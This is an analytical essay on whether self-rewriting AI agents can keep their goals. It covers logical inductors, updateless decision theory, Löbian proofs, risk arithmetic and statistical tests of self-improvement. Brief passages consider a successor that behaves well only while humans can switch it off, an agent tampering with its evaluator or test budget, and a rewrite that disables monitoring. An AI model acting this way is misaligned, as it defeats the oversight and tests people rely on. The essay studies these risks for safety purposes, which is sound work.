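Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. H is a switch that is off when the later price is at or below the threshold and turns on gradually just above it. A sharp switch would bring back the liar paradox, because a sentence could then be true exactly when its own later price is at or below the threshold. The sign ≳ means that the left side may be less than the right, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows.

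Suppose an agent wants to know whether a program that takes a year to run will return an even number. Today it gives the claim a probability of 50 per cent. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that, after studying the program for another month, it will give the claim more than 80 per cent. The theorem requires that, in the limit, the agent now give at least 0.8 × 0.3 = 24 per cent to both things being true: its later probability will be above 80 per cent, and the program will return an even number. So if the agent learned today that its later probability will be above 80 per cent, it should already give the claim at least about 80 per cent, even without knowing what its later self will have noticed in the code.

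This again holds because a trader could otherwise exploit the inductor. Suppose the inductor prices the combined claim at only 21 cents, while a share in "the later price will be high" costs 30 cents. The trader buys one share in the combined claim and sells 0.7 shares in the high price, each for a total of 21 cents, so the deal costs nothing. If the later price turns out low, both kinds of share are worthless. If it turns out high, the trader owes 70 cents and holds a share that it can sell for at least 80. If the inductor kept making this mistake, the trader would gain at least 10 cents each time the price came out high, and its profits would have no limit.

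Löb's theorem does not interfere, because the inductor never assumes that all its later conclusions will be true. It trusts each later opinion as much as it will be confident in that opinion at the time. This is close to the trust from experience that Christiano described, but here it follows from a precise condition. The inductor can endorse later conclusions that it cannot predict, and it loses no strength, since its later self has seen more proofs. An algorithm exists, although a reply in one forum discussion called the method computable but not practical.

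### Why the next rewrite is not covered

Logical induction has the most trouble meeting the requirement that errors be rare. The self-trust theorem guarantees that the shortfall eventually stays within any given margin of error, but it does not specify when. The theorem would still hold if the shortfall were 0.5 every day up to the billionth and 1/n on each later day n. It therefore gives no assurance about any of the twenty rewrites an AI might make in its first five thousand days.

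A market can still be a logical inductor even if someone maliciously chooses its prices for the first five thousand days, because it can lose only a finite amount in a finite number of days. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to compute much. More computing power moves the agent further along the sequence, but without a known rate of improvement, nobody can work out how far it has to go before its judgement of a rewrite can be trusted.

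Inductors also improve by losing money to traders that exploit their mistakes, which shifts the prices and makes those mistakes less common. This works for predicting digits of π, where being wrong a thousand times does no harm. But an agent that wrongly approves a successor with different goals may never get to correct its prices, because the successor will have taken over.

An early attempt to extend this kind of trust from beliefs to actions had related restrictions. It showed that, in the limit and for a fixed number of steps, an agent built on a logical inductor will prefer its own choices to those of any rival procedure it can compute efficiently in advance. The proof assumed that the agent judges well what would have followed from actions it did not take. It did not cover a number of steps that grows over time, because each added step requires more approximate equalities to hold, and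 each may take longer than the last to become accurate. It also did not cover rivals whose choices depend on the inductor's own prices. The result leaves out the successors that matter most, because an equally capable successor would usually be too complex for the agent to compute in advance.

### An agent with no reason to override itself

*Understanding Trust*, the 2025 paper by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, approaches the problem through decisions instead of beliefs. They say an agent trusts another agent, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. The theorems, which Demski and colleagues call mathematical sketches, are about agents that maximise expected utility.

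Many ordinary decision rules fail this standard even when nothing is wrong with the agent's beliefs. Suppose Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 100 dollars if the agent would have paid the 10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 45 dollars on average (half of 100 minus half of 10). Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses the agent 10 dollars, so an agent that reconsiders will refuse. Before the toss, it would therefore have wanted to rewrite itself to pay. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew how the coin landed.

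One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, selects a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. It never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, provided that a policy's value depends only on the agent's resulting behaviour and not on whether the agent rewrote itself to produce it. This assumption is called policy fairness. For any policy that uses self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, and by assumption the two have the same value. But an agent that has planned every response in advance does not have to trust a later self, and no realistic agent could plan that much.

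UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, when the agent needs it. This is more realistic but can leave the agent badly coordinated with itself. For example, an agent might have to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first press. It earns 10 dollars for green twice, 5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, red is the better choice both times. A second theorem rules out such cases by assuming policy coordination, which means that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its individual actions must look at least as good too. Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this either, because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its decisions are good.

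Their main theorem is about an agent that reasons about its own decision rule. It states that, under five assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

- *Limited self-modification.* A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response cannot itself be a self-modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* Forcing a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and then giving the same response anyway.
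- *Faith in joint argmax.* "Argmax" means the option with the highest value. The agent considers pairs of actions, one for now and one for later, and expects to do at least as well by leaving the later action to a search for the best pair as it would by naming the best pair outright.
- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the later action its rule would choose on its own also belongs to the best pair.
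- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know which action will result.

An agent that can lock in its evening route in the morning shows how these work together. Suppose the best route is worth 8. Fine-grained fairness means that locking in a route is worth the same as taking it freely, which is at most 8. Faith in joint argmax means that the agent expects at least 8 if a search for the best pair picks the route. Action coordination implies that the agent's ordinary rule would pick the same route, and knowledge of the decision procedure implies that the evening self will use that rule. Locking in the route therefore gains nothing. But if the agent expected its evening self to miscalculate and get only 7, it would prefer to lock in the route now.

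The argument comes close to requiring the agent to predict its evening choice. Demski and colleagues compare faith in joint argmax to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. They say this almost violates the principle that an agent should be able to trust choices it cannot foresee. The argument also makes an assumption that is not on the numbered list. It treats the agent's probabilities as those of a logically omniscient reasoner, which already knows all the consequences of its beliefs and so never has to estimate the result of a long calculation. A real agent considering a rewrite is uncertain about such results.

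The decision rule stays the same indefinitely, so the agent loses no strength. But the theorem assumes freedom from error, and nobody could run the agent it describes. The conclusion is also modest, because an agent with no strict preference for modifying itself may still do so when two options are tied. Nor does having no reason to overrule its evening self show that an agent can judge a cleverer successor. Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can loosen but not remove the limit on self-modification, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

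### Doing without omniscience

Demski and colleagues started from logical induction, the obvious replacement for omniscience, and ran into two problems. First, an updateless agent acts on what it would have wanted to commit to at the outset, when an inductor's beliefs are close to arbitrary. Second, a full description of the agent's future beliefs is much longer than any sentence it currently has an opinion about, so it cannot weigh the possible belief states against each other. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modified inductor that deals with the second problem, but the paper offers only conjectures about how to complete the theory.

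An unreviewed 2026 draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to go further. It argues that if faith in joint argmax fails by some amount ε, the agent can prefer a self-modification by at most ε. Errors elsewhere in the argument add to this amount but do not multiply it. The draft also argues that the average of these errors over all rounds goes to zero for a learning agent that keeps estimating the value of its actions.

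A guarantee that the average error tends to zero is weak for rewrites, because full-size errors can still recur forever. Suppose the error is 1 on every round whose number is a perfect square, and 0 on the rest. The first 10,000 rounds contain 100 errors, an average of 0.01, and the first million contain 1,000, an average of 0.001. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors is stronger in this respect, because it guarantees that the shortfall itself tends to zero.

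The draft's most general version also requires the agent to explore by trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though in a shrinking share of rounds. The rewards for each combination must keep the same average. The agent need not carry out irreversible self-modifications, because it can learn what one is worth by voluntarily giving the responses that the modification would produce. Avoiding them is sensible, but ordinary actions can be irreversible too. A rewrite that makes an agent more capable may also create situations in which the agent's earlier rewards are a poor guide.

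The draft leaves open what happens when the successor has its own inductor. The self-trust theorem relates one market's prices on two dates. A successor with a different inductor is a second market with its own prices, and the theorem doesn't justify relying on those prices in the first market. When one agent can justifiably rely on another that reasons separately is now a central question in Demski's research.

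The old agent can learn from experience to trust its successor on some kinds of claims. Suppose it has watched the successor assign a probability of about 80 per cent to each of a thousand mathematical claims, and about 800 turned out to be true. Traders in the old agent's market can profit by copying the successor's prices, so the old agent comes to adopt them for claims of that kind. But it learns nothing this way about claims that no one has yet settled, including whether the successor will keep its goals once it is in charge. The draft suggests building on *Communication & Trust*, a 2025 manuscript by Demski. The old agent would pass on the set of claims that matter for its decisions, together with a commitment to judge them reliably, instead of predicting what its successor will do. So far this is a suggestion in an open-questions section, and no theorem supports it.

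### A proof that there will be proofs

One recent result stays close to ordinary logic, as did the kind Fallenstein found easier to imagine. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor considers a program that must answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it will accept a given program as its successor. The designers want the program and all its successors to take the chocolate.

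The natural first attempt is to call a program good if it and every later program in any chain of successors it starts take the chocolate. A program called Bot takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only if the formal system T proves that the successor is good. Bot cannot accept a copy of itself, because to prove Bot good, T would have to prove that any program it can prove good really is good, which the Löbian obstacle again prevents.

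Payor changes the definition so that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T *proves* are good in this same sense. Bot accepts a successor exactly when T proves that the successor is good. Bot therefore meets the second condition by its own rule, and it is good because it also takes the chocolate. T can prove this from Bot's program without assuming that T is sound, so Bot accepts a copy of itself.

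The definition refers to itself, so it might have many solutions. Löb's theorem, which also prevents Bot from trusting T, implies that T proves all the solutions equivalent, so versions of Bot that use different ones can accept each other. One commenter had worried that they would reject each other, but withdrew the objection for this reason.

People outside the system who believe that T is sound can conclude that the first successor is good, because T proves it. That successor therefore takes the chocolate, and its own successors are provably good in turn. Bot never draws these conclusions itself. It knows that each generation will have a proof about the next, which is enough under Payor's definition. Payor describes the result as a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions.

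Bot accepts successors without predicting which programs they will accept, and every generation uses the same T. If T is sound and the hardware works, no generation refuses the chocolate. Payor also expects the construction to carry over to real programs that search for proofs, but says the idea is not new, crediting it to a forum user called Giles some 13 years earlier. Payor also describes the method as brittle. For example, Bot rejects a program that accepts successors after finding a proof that a proof of their goodness *exists*. To accept it, Bot would have to infer that whatever T proves to be provable is provable, which again requires trusting T.

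Another commenter asked whether each generation could be allowed a chance of failure small enough that the whole series would almost certainly keep taking the chocolate. Someone replied by asking why anyone would trust the probabilities on the safety questions that matter, noting that a logical inductor's distortions only have to be finite in the long run.

Whether Payor's definition works also depends on the kind of goal. Every generation has to take chocolate, so any failure happens in a particular generation. Suppose the goal is instead that someone eventually presses the button. The matching definition would call a program good if it presses the button itself or hands over only to a successor that T proves good. Now take a program that never presses the button and always hands over to an exact copy of itself. Let G be the statement that this program is good. Since the program never presses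 the button, G holds exactly if T proves G. T therefore proves □G → G, and by Löb's theorem it proves G, even though the button is never pressed. Keeping the same goals through every rewrite resembles taking chocolate, so Payor's method might suit that goal, but the method would also approve a series of AIs that each leave the final safety check to the next.

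## How much confidence a series of rewrites needs

The commenter on Payor's result wanted each generation's chance of failure to be small enough that the whole series would almost certainly succeed. That threshold depends first on the number of rewrites. Fallenstein had billions in mind and Christiano only tens of important ones, so they would have asked for very different levels of reliability even if they had agreed about everything else.

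### Independent failures

Suppose each rewrite has the same chance e of corrupting the agent's goals, whatever happened before, and that corrupted goals never recover. The goals then remain intact after n rewrites with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For this probability to be 99 per cent, e can be at most about 0.01/n.

| Rewrites | Largest risk per rewrite for 99 per cent success | Chance of success if each rewrite fails 1 time in 1,000 |
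|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 99 per cent |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 37 per cent |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | practically zero |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | practically zero |

Fallenstein gave MIRI the figure of 1 in 100 billion, adding that a risk this low at every step would be sufficient but not strictly necessary. A reasoner that errs once in 1,000 rewrites would very probably keep its goals through ten large improvements, but would have no hope of keeping them through a billion. Accepting a 90 per cent chance of success allows about ten times the risk at each step, but for a billion rewrites that is still only 1 in 10 billion.

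The risk of each rewrite can also change along the way. A participant in the forum discussions pointed out that if the first rewrite fails 1 time in 100, the second 1 time in 1,000, the third 1 time in 10,000 and so on, the total risk stays below 2 per cent forever. This could happen if each version were much better than the last at judging rewrites, though another participant doubted that anyone could know this in advance. The risk of each rewrite has to fall quickly enough to keep the total low. If the nth rewrite fails with probability 0.01/n², the total risk never exceeds 1.7 per cent, but with 0.01/n it reaches about 19 per cent after a billion rewrites and keeps rising towards certainty.

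### Errors that someone can undo

Treating every error as final is too pessimistic for most software, since developers routinely reverse bad changes. In a simple model that allows recovery, a sound agent becomes faulty with probability e at each step, and a faulty one recovers with probability r. In the long run, the agent must become faulty as often as it recovers. If x is the share of time it spends faulty, then e(1 − x) = rx, which gives x = e/(e + r).

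If e is 1 in 1,000 and r is 1 in 5, an error lasts five steps on average and the agent is in error about 0.5 per cent of the time, even after a billion rewrites. Without repair, the agent would have a 37 per cent chance of still being sound after 1,000 rewrites.

If 1 error in 1,000 is irreversible, perhaps because the change switches off the monitoring, such an error occurs about once in a million rewrites. Repairing the other errors therefore lets the agent make a thousand times as many rewrites at the same risk. Its chance of avoiding an irreversible error is 99 per cent over 10,000 rewrites, 37 per cent over a million, and practically zero over a billion.

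A faulty agent may also do lasting damage before anyone repairs it. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so at each step it spends in error, the rate of irreversible failures rises from one to about six per million steps. The longest series with a 99 per cent chance of success then shrinks from 10,000 rewrites to about 1,700, so slow detection can cause more failures than the irreversible errors do.

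The chance of repair also differs from one kind of error to another. A crash is easy to notice, but Salib argued that an AI whose goals have changed would want to keep the new ones, and r may be close to zero for a fault in the part that looks for faults. How long a series an agent can survive therefore depends on how often it makes errors that escape repair, and its overall error rate is a poor guide to that.

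### Failures with a common cause

Failures need not be independent either. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that an agent's method of judging rewrites is sound, and a 1 per cent chance that it has a flaw that will eventually let a bad rewrite through. The total risk is at most 1 per cent, whether the agent makes ten rewrites or a billion.

Over a series of rewrites, shared errors are preferable to independent errors of the same frequency, although they did harm in Christiano's voting scheme. If each of ten rewrites has a 1 per cent risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6 per cent when the failures are independent, but only 1 per cent when the rewrites always succeed or fail together.

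Yudkowsky's argument for proof in the forum discussions depended on this difference. He wanted an agent that could rewrite itself a billion times without a significant independent chance of critical failure each time. Proofs from a fixed set of axioms come close, because if the axioms are true and the checker works, every theorem is true. Suppose the axioms or the checker have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, and that otherwise a hardware error spoils one proof in 10 trillion. A billion proofs then carry a total risk of about 0.11 per cent, nearly all of it from the axioms and the checker. Yudkowsky thought that even a solution without theorems might need to share this property with logic.

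Human judgement has shared errors too, such as a mistaken theory that affects every decision. But people also misread a line or lose concentration, and these slips vary from one decision to the next. In a billion decisions, even a very rare slip has many chances to occur.

### A risk score that does not rise

Steinhardt's alternative to logic was the martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. A risk score only needs to be a supermartingale, which means its expected next value is no higher than its present one.

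Suppose an agent's score starts at 1, and the agent fails if the score reaches 100. Each rewrite moves the score up or down by one point with equal probability. If the score reaches 0, it stays there and the agent is safe. The chance that the score ever reaches 100 is 1 per cent, however many rewrites follow.

This follows from adding up the scores of 1,000 such agents. The total starts at 1,000, and its expected value never changes because upward and downward moves balance. Each failed agent accounts for 100 points and no agent has a negative score, so on average at most ten agents fail. In general, the chance that a non-negative score of this kind ever reaches the failure level is at most the starting score divided by that level.

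A single rewrite can still be very dangerous. An agent with a score of 99 has a 50 per cent chance of failing at the next step. The total chance of failure stays low because few agents reach such a score, and the failures are concentrated among those that do.

Steinhardt had already used such scores in robotics. *Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Steinhardt and Tedrake, 2011) uses them to bound the chance that a machine under random disturbance leaves a safe region. In one example, a controller balances a pendulum upright, with a new disturbance every hundredth of a second, and fails if the pendulum tilts more than 30 degrees. For a fairly wide range of starting positions, Steinhardt and Tedrake proved that the chance of failure within an hour, or 360,000 steps, is below 1 in 1,000. This averages less than 1 in 360 million per step, which they established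 without having to observe hundreds of millions of steps.

The pendulum result supports Steinhardt's claim that an agent can have high confidence over many uncertain steps without proving its own logic sound. But the result is still a mathematical proof that starts from known equations of motion and an assumed form of noise, and its strength depends heavily on those assumptions. In another example, a spoked wheel without a rim rolls down a slope of randomly varying steepness. With a simplified description of the noise, the method guaranteed at least even odds that the wheel would still be rolling after about 12,600 impacts with the ground, but a more faithful description reduced that number to 50.

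The agent in the scoring example also had a state of permanent safety. Steinhardt and Tedrake point out that if noise persists at the point where a system is supposed to settle, no true supermartingale exists (at least when the system's behaviour is smooth enough). They therefore let the expected score rise by a small amount c at each step. The bound on the chance of failure becomes

(starting score + total of the allowed rises) / failure level.

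If c is 0.001 in the example, the bound is 2 per cent after 1,000 rewrites. After 99,000 it reaches 100 per cent and is useless.

Fallenstein tried to work out how the proposal would apply to an AI by imagining a civilisation that controls some share of the universe's resources and dies out if that share falls to zero. If its strategy never lowers the expected share, its chance of surviving forever is at least as large as its present share. But this does not help it find such a strategy, and she thought the martingale mostly restated the problem. Steinhardt replied that restating a problem can help people find new approaches. For example, an agent might take a risk only if it expects to learn enough from it to reduce later risks by a corresponding amount.

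Fallenstein's objection becomes stronger given how precisely the agent must know its score. To keep the bound at 2 per cent over a billion rewrites, the expected rise can be at most a billionth of a point per rewrite. The score in the example moves by a whole point each time, so detecting such a small trend by observation would take roughly a billion billion rewrites. The agent would instead need a reliable theory of how rewrites affect its goals, comparable to the equations for the pendulum, and nobody has one. Steinhardt's method shows how to use such a theory, but Fallenstein was right that it does not supply one.

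### What testing can show

Testing can replace theory when the acceptable risk is not too small. If something fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N, so N trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials, and showing that it is below 1 in 100 billion takes about 300 billion.

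At one trial per second, 300 billion trials take about 9,500 years, but a million computers working in parallel would finish in under four days. An advanced AI might therefore be able to run that many trials if each one is short.

Making the trials representative is harder, because Fallenstein was concerned with how a rewrite works once the AI has become far more capable. Suppose a successor behaves well only while people can switch it off. If every trial takes place while people are in control, even 300 billion successful trials leave its behaviour afterwards unknown.

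Repeating a check works well when its errors are random and independent. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a bound for an agent that runs a check N times on each proposal and takes the majority verdict. If the check is right at least two-thirds of the time, the chance of a wrong majority is at most e^(−N/18), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, ten proposals need 125 checks each, and a billion proposals need only 456 each. Repetition removes errors that come from the check's own random choices, but not errors that recur in every run because the check misinterprets the proposal.

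### Statistical tests with a fixed error budget

Researchers have recently begun to apply such calculations to AI agents that modify themselves, mostly by changing their prompts, tools and workflows. The usual rule is to keep any change that scores higher on a small test set. *PACE* (2026) describes this as running many uncorrected significance tests on the same data, so that changes that score higher by chance are mistaken for improvements. In experiments on question answering and programming, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) found that about 46 per cent of the changes accepted under this rule were no better than what they replaced.

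*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule. A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber designed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and set a fixed error budget for the whole series of rewrites. With a budget of 1 per cent, the chance of wrongly accepting a change is at most 0.5 per cent on the first test, 0.17 per cent on the second, and 1 per cent divided by k(k + 1) on the kth. These limits add up to 1 per cent over an infinite series, so the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most 1 per cent, even if each proposal depends on what happened before.

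Strict tests late in the series need surprisingly few extra test cases. One of Wu and colleagues' formulas gives a sample size large enough for a 90 per cent chance of accepting a change that raises the average score by ten percentage points. With the 1 per cent budget, that sample size is about 2,900 test cases for the first proposal and about 13,800 for the billionth.

These numbers are far below 300 billion because testing whether a change raises the *average* score is easier. The small probability is the chance of being wrong about that average. A successor that scores ten points higher on average but causes a disaster once in a million cases would almost certainly pass, because such a rare event hardly affects the average. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover rare catastrophic losses.

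The guarantee also depends on conditions that a thorough self-improver might break. The scoring rule and the distribution of test cases must stay the same. The test must use fresh evidence, drawn after the agent has chosen the candidate. The agent must be unable to alter the evaluator, its own access to the test data or the record of how much of the budget it has used. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) also assumes a fixed distribution for its guarantee, which covers a finite run.

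Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, explains why the conditions are hard to meet. An agent that changes itself may produce the data it learns from, the evaluator that judges it and the components it can choose among, but the standard theorems assume that these are independent of the agent. When that assumption fails, the theorems' conclusions may still be true, but they are no longer guaranteed. Sengupta also uses a fixed error budget, and leaves open, as a conjecture, whether the guarantees hold when the agent influences its own tests.

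The experiments so far are small. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 series of 40 rounds in which a program adjusted its settings for numerical integration. When the program relied on a quick screening test, 76.5 per cent of the series accepted at least one change that did not improve it. With the error budget, none did, but the tests used nearly nine times as many cases. The true error rate could still be as high as about 0.19 per cent, given zero errors in 2,000 series. Testing each change separately at the 5 per cent level also produced no errors and used slightly fewer cases, so this experiment does not show that the overall budget was necessary. In a run with an image classifier, the method accepted a change that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, then rejected a second whose apparent gain of 0.4 points disappeared on fresh samples.

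Gao and colleagues use a looser standard to reject fewer good changes. They limit the expected *share* of accepted changes that make the agent worse by more than a chosen tolerance. Their guarantee assumes a known limit on the bias that comes from reusing test data. In their experiments, the share of accepted changes that were no better than their predecessors fell to 2.78 per cent. This standard suits an agent that can recover from mistakes, but it is much too weak if one bad change is fatal, because a 5 per cent limit allows five bad changes in 100 accepted.

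With a fixed budget, improvement may eventually have to stop. The preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a gate that classifies proposals by measured features on which safe and unsafe proposals overlap. In the main example, a gate that lets through one unsafe proposal in a million can accept only about 87 safe ones in a million. A verifier that proves each accepted change safe has no such trade-off, and Scrivens puts its figure at 500,000 safe proposals accepted per million.

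The figure of 87 applies to features on which safe and unsafe proposals differ by one standard deviation. With 25 independent features of that quality, the combined difference would be five standard deviations, and the same gate would accept about 60 per cent of safe proposals. The gate's limit therefore depends on how much information it can get about each proposal. The verifier is also limited. The version that Scrivens tested proves that a change is too small to leave a region already known to be safe, so a series of large changes would need a different proof.

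Wu and colleagues reach a related result. If each test's evidence has a fixed maximum strength and the error allowances add up to a finite total, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, so the agent eventually stops improving. The agent can avoid this by gathering more evidence for each later test, and the figures of 2,900 and 13,800 test cases suggest that the extra evidence need not be large.

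Growth in the agent itself may cause more trouble. According to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), a self-modifying agent keeps its guarantee of learning successfully whatever the data look like only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of the models it can become, meaning roughly how many different patterns they can fit. Without a limit, a successor could match any set of examples and still be wrong about new cases. The proposed safeguard accepts a change only if it improves the validation score by a set margin and keeps the model below a capacity cap. Somebody has to choose that cap before knowing how capable later agents will need to be.

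## How reliable human judgement and machine-checked proof have been

Nobody can yet change the mechanisms of their own reasoning, so nobody has measured how well people judge such changes. But psychologists have measured how well people predict how ordinary life will change them. There is also some evidence about how often mathematicians publish mistakes and what goes wrong in software that comes with a machine-checked proof.

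### How well people foresee their own changes

For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Some participants described themselves as they had been ten years earlier, and others as they expected to be in ten years. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the recollections of 40-year-olds, since both cover the decade from 30 to 40. At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered.

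One of the studies asked 2,717 people to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. The gap between predicted and remembered change was larger for values than for personality (standardised coefficients of 0.46 and 0.14). It was smaller among people over 50 but did not disappear. If this result is sound, people are overconfident that their values will stay the same, which matters because a self-modifying agent has to preserve its values.

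Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study by Quoidbach and colleagues relied on memory instead of measured change. For personality, the study partly answers this objection with a separate survey that tested 3,808 Americans twice, about nine years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the Americans' two tests scored 0.52. The French participants' recollections scored 0.51 when compared with their present selves, and their predictions scored 0.65. Remembered change was therefore about as large as measured change, and predicted change was smaller. The study has no such check for values.

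The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more serious problem, which the science writer David Berreby explained. Suppose Anna has a 40 per cent chance of changing each of five favourites, such as her favourite food and music. Her best prediction for each one is "the same", so she predicts no changes, although she should expect two. Similarly, someone who is equally likely to become two points more outgoing or two points less should predict no change, but will change by two points. Even people who made the best possible predictions would therefore show the "illusion". Berreby counted only one study in the paper that compared like with like. A follow-up avoids the problem by asking 1,163 adults simply how much they had changed as people and how much they expected to change. It found the same gap, but nobody can check answers to such a vague question against a measurement.

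Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) later followed the same people over time in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, testing 155 American college students a year apart and 203 graduating students four months apart. Averaged over personality, values and a quiz, the students' predictions understated their actual change by 0.72 standard deviations. Their recollections also understated it, by 0.51, rather than exaggerating it.

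Some of this "actual change" is probably noise, because people who fill in a questionnaire twice rarely give identical answers, and the difference counts as change. Predictions contain less of this noise because participants make them in the same sitting as their current ratings. When Molouki and colleagues repeated their two personality questionnaires after two weeks, the answers correlated at 0.80 for the shorter questionnaire and 0.92 for the longer. The longer questionnaire was also the only measure that did not show the general pattern of underestimated change. Noise would produce this result, but one measure in one group of students is not enough to establish that it did.

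The students expected to improve, but on most measures about as many declined as improved. Neither noise nor Ellenberg's point can explain this optimism, because both would produce upward and downward errors that cancel out. On one scale from 0 to 100, students whose personality ratings fell by an average of 12 points had predicted a rise of about 4, and those whose ratings rose by 13 had predicted a rise of about 8. An emulation with this bias would tend to overlook the harmful effects of a proposed change, which are the most important ones for it to notice.

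Whether people underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change depends on the measure. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) used ratings that 2,390 American adults gave three times over about 18 years. They found that 36 per cent had expected too little change over the second half of that period, 38 per cent had been accurate, and 26 per cent had expected too much. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reanalysed the survey and concluded that people do underestimate change. In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) confirmed that, ignoring direction, people had predicted an average change of 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and experienced 0.97. But counting direction, they had expected 0.26 points too much improvement.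 All these figures are compatible, and Ellenberg's objection applies to the comparison of 0.82 with 0.97.

People seem to misjudge how much people in general change, as well as how much they themselves do. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much different characteristics change over a lifetime, then compared their answers with surveys that followed 166,971 people. The respondents thought personality changes less than nearly everything else on the list. In the surveys, it changed about as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often more.

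Steinhardt was therefore right that people predict themselves somewhat reliably, since even the most critical of these studies found only modest errors. But errors of one scale point or more are common, and most of the studies cover only one decade of ordinary life. None of them suggests an error rate nearly as low as 1 in 1,000, let alone the 1 in 100 billion that Fallenstein mentioned.

### Whether values last

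Evidence on the stability of values is thin. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports that only a handful of studies have followed the same adults over time, most of them for between three months and three years. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two much longer German surveys, one of highly educated peace activists and one representative of the population. They found that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than in youth, and noted that this contradicts the consensus among researchers.

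These surveys measure the priority people give to broad values such as tradition or achievement. A small shift in those priorities might not affect what a person would do with great power, or it might matter a great deal in a situation she has never faced, and the survey results aren't enough to distinguish these cases. The surveys do show that values shift even in people who keep the same brain and are not trying to change it.

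Values can move much further over many generations. Beckstead and the commenter disagreed about this kind of change. The commenter doubted that cultural change counts as successful self-modification if earlier people would be appalled by the result.

Surveys help somewhat with the factual part of this dispute. According to *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, older Europeans give more weight to conservation values, such as tradition and security, and less to personal success and power. People may become more conservative with age, in which case a population might keep the same mixture of values forever. Or each generation may keep the values it grew up with, in which case the population's values change as old people die. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations, and even the longest panel surveys cover only decades, whereas Beckstead was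 considering all of human history.

The rest of the disagreement is about whose standard counts. Most people today are glad that their ancestors did not make support for slavery permanent, but they judge by their present values. An AI whose goals had drifted would be just as pleased with the outcome. Its designers are in the ancestors' position, so for Fallenstein's purpose the ancestors' standard is the relevant one, and culture fails it. The designers might still want some change, because they expect to be wrong about some moral questions too. They would then need a way to tell which changes they would accept after learning more, and cultural history offers no reliable way to do that.

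### Errors in published mathematics

Mathematical proof is about the most careful reasoning people do without a machine to check it. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2022) found almost no data on how often it goes wrong, so he compiled some from 84 reviews of published papers. The reviews were written by George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley who read the papers more carefully than most reviewers. Lamport counted 28 reviews that reported a serious error, 11 of which reported that a result was false. Two of the papers with false theorems relied on other papers that Bergman had found to be wrong.

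The sample is small, covers one branch of algebra and depends on Lamport's judgement of what counts as serious. Informal guesses by mathematicians are lower. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, which collects many such cases, cites one guess of 1 per cent and another of 1 in 333. Suppose a reasoner needed a new published-quality argument for every rewrite, and any error was fatal. Even at an error rate of 1 in 333, it would have about a 97 per cent chance of surviving ten rewrites and about a 5 per cent chance of surviving a thousand.

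But a flawed proof often has a true conclusion, and an agent that adopts a good rewrite for a bad reason comes to no immediate harm. Ralph Boas, an editor of the journal that published Bergman's reviews, is said to have estimated that most new results are true and that perhaps half of the proofs are wrong. The mathematician Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition by German publishers. By one account, she could repair all but one of the papers without major changes to the theorems. Mathematicians' sense of what is true is apparently more reliable than their written arguments.

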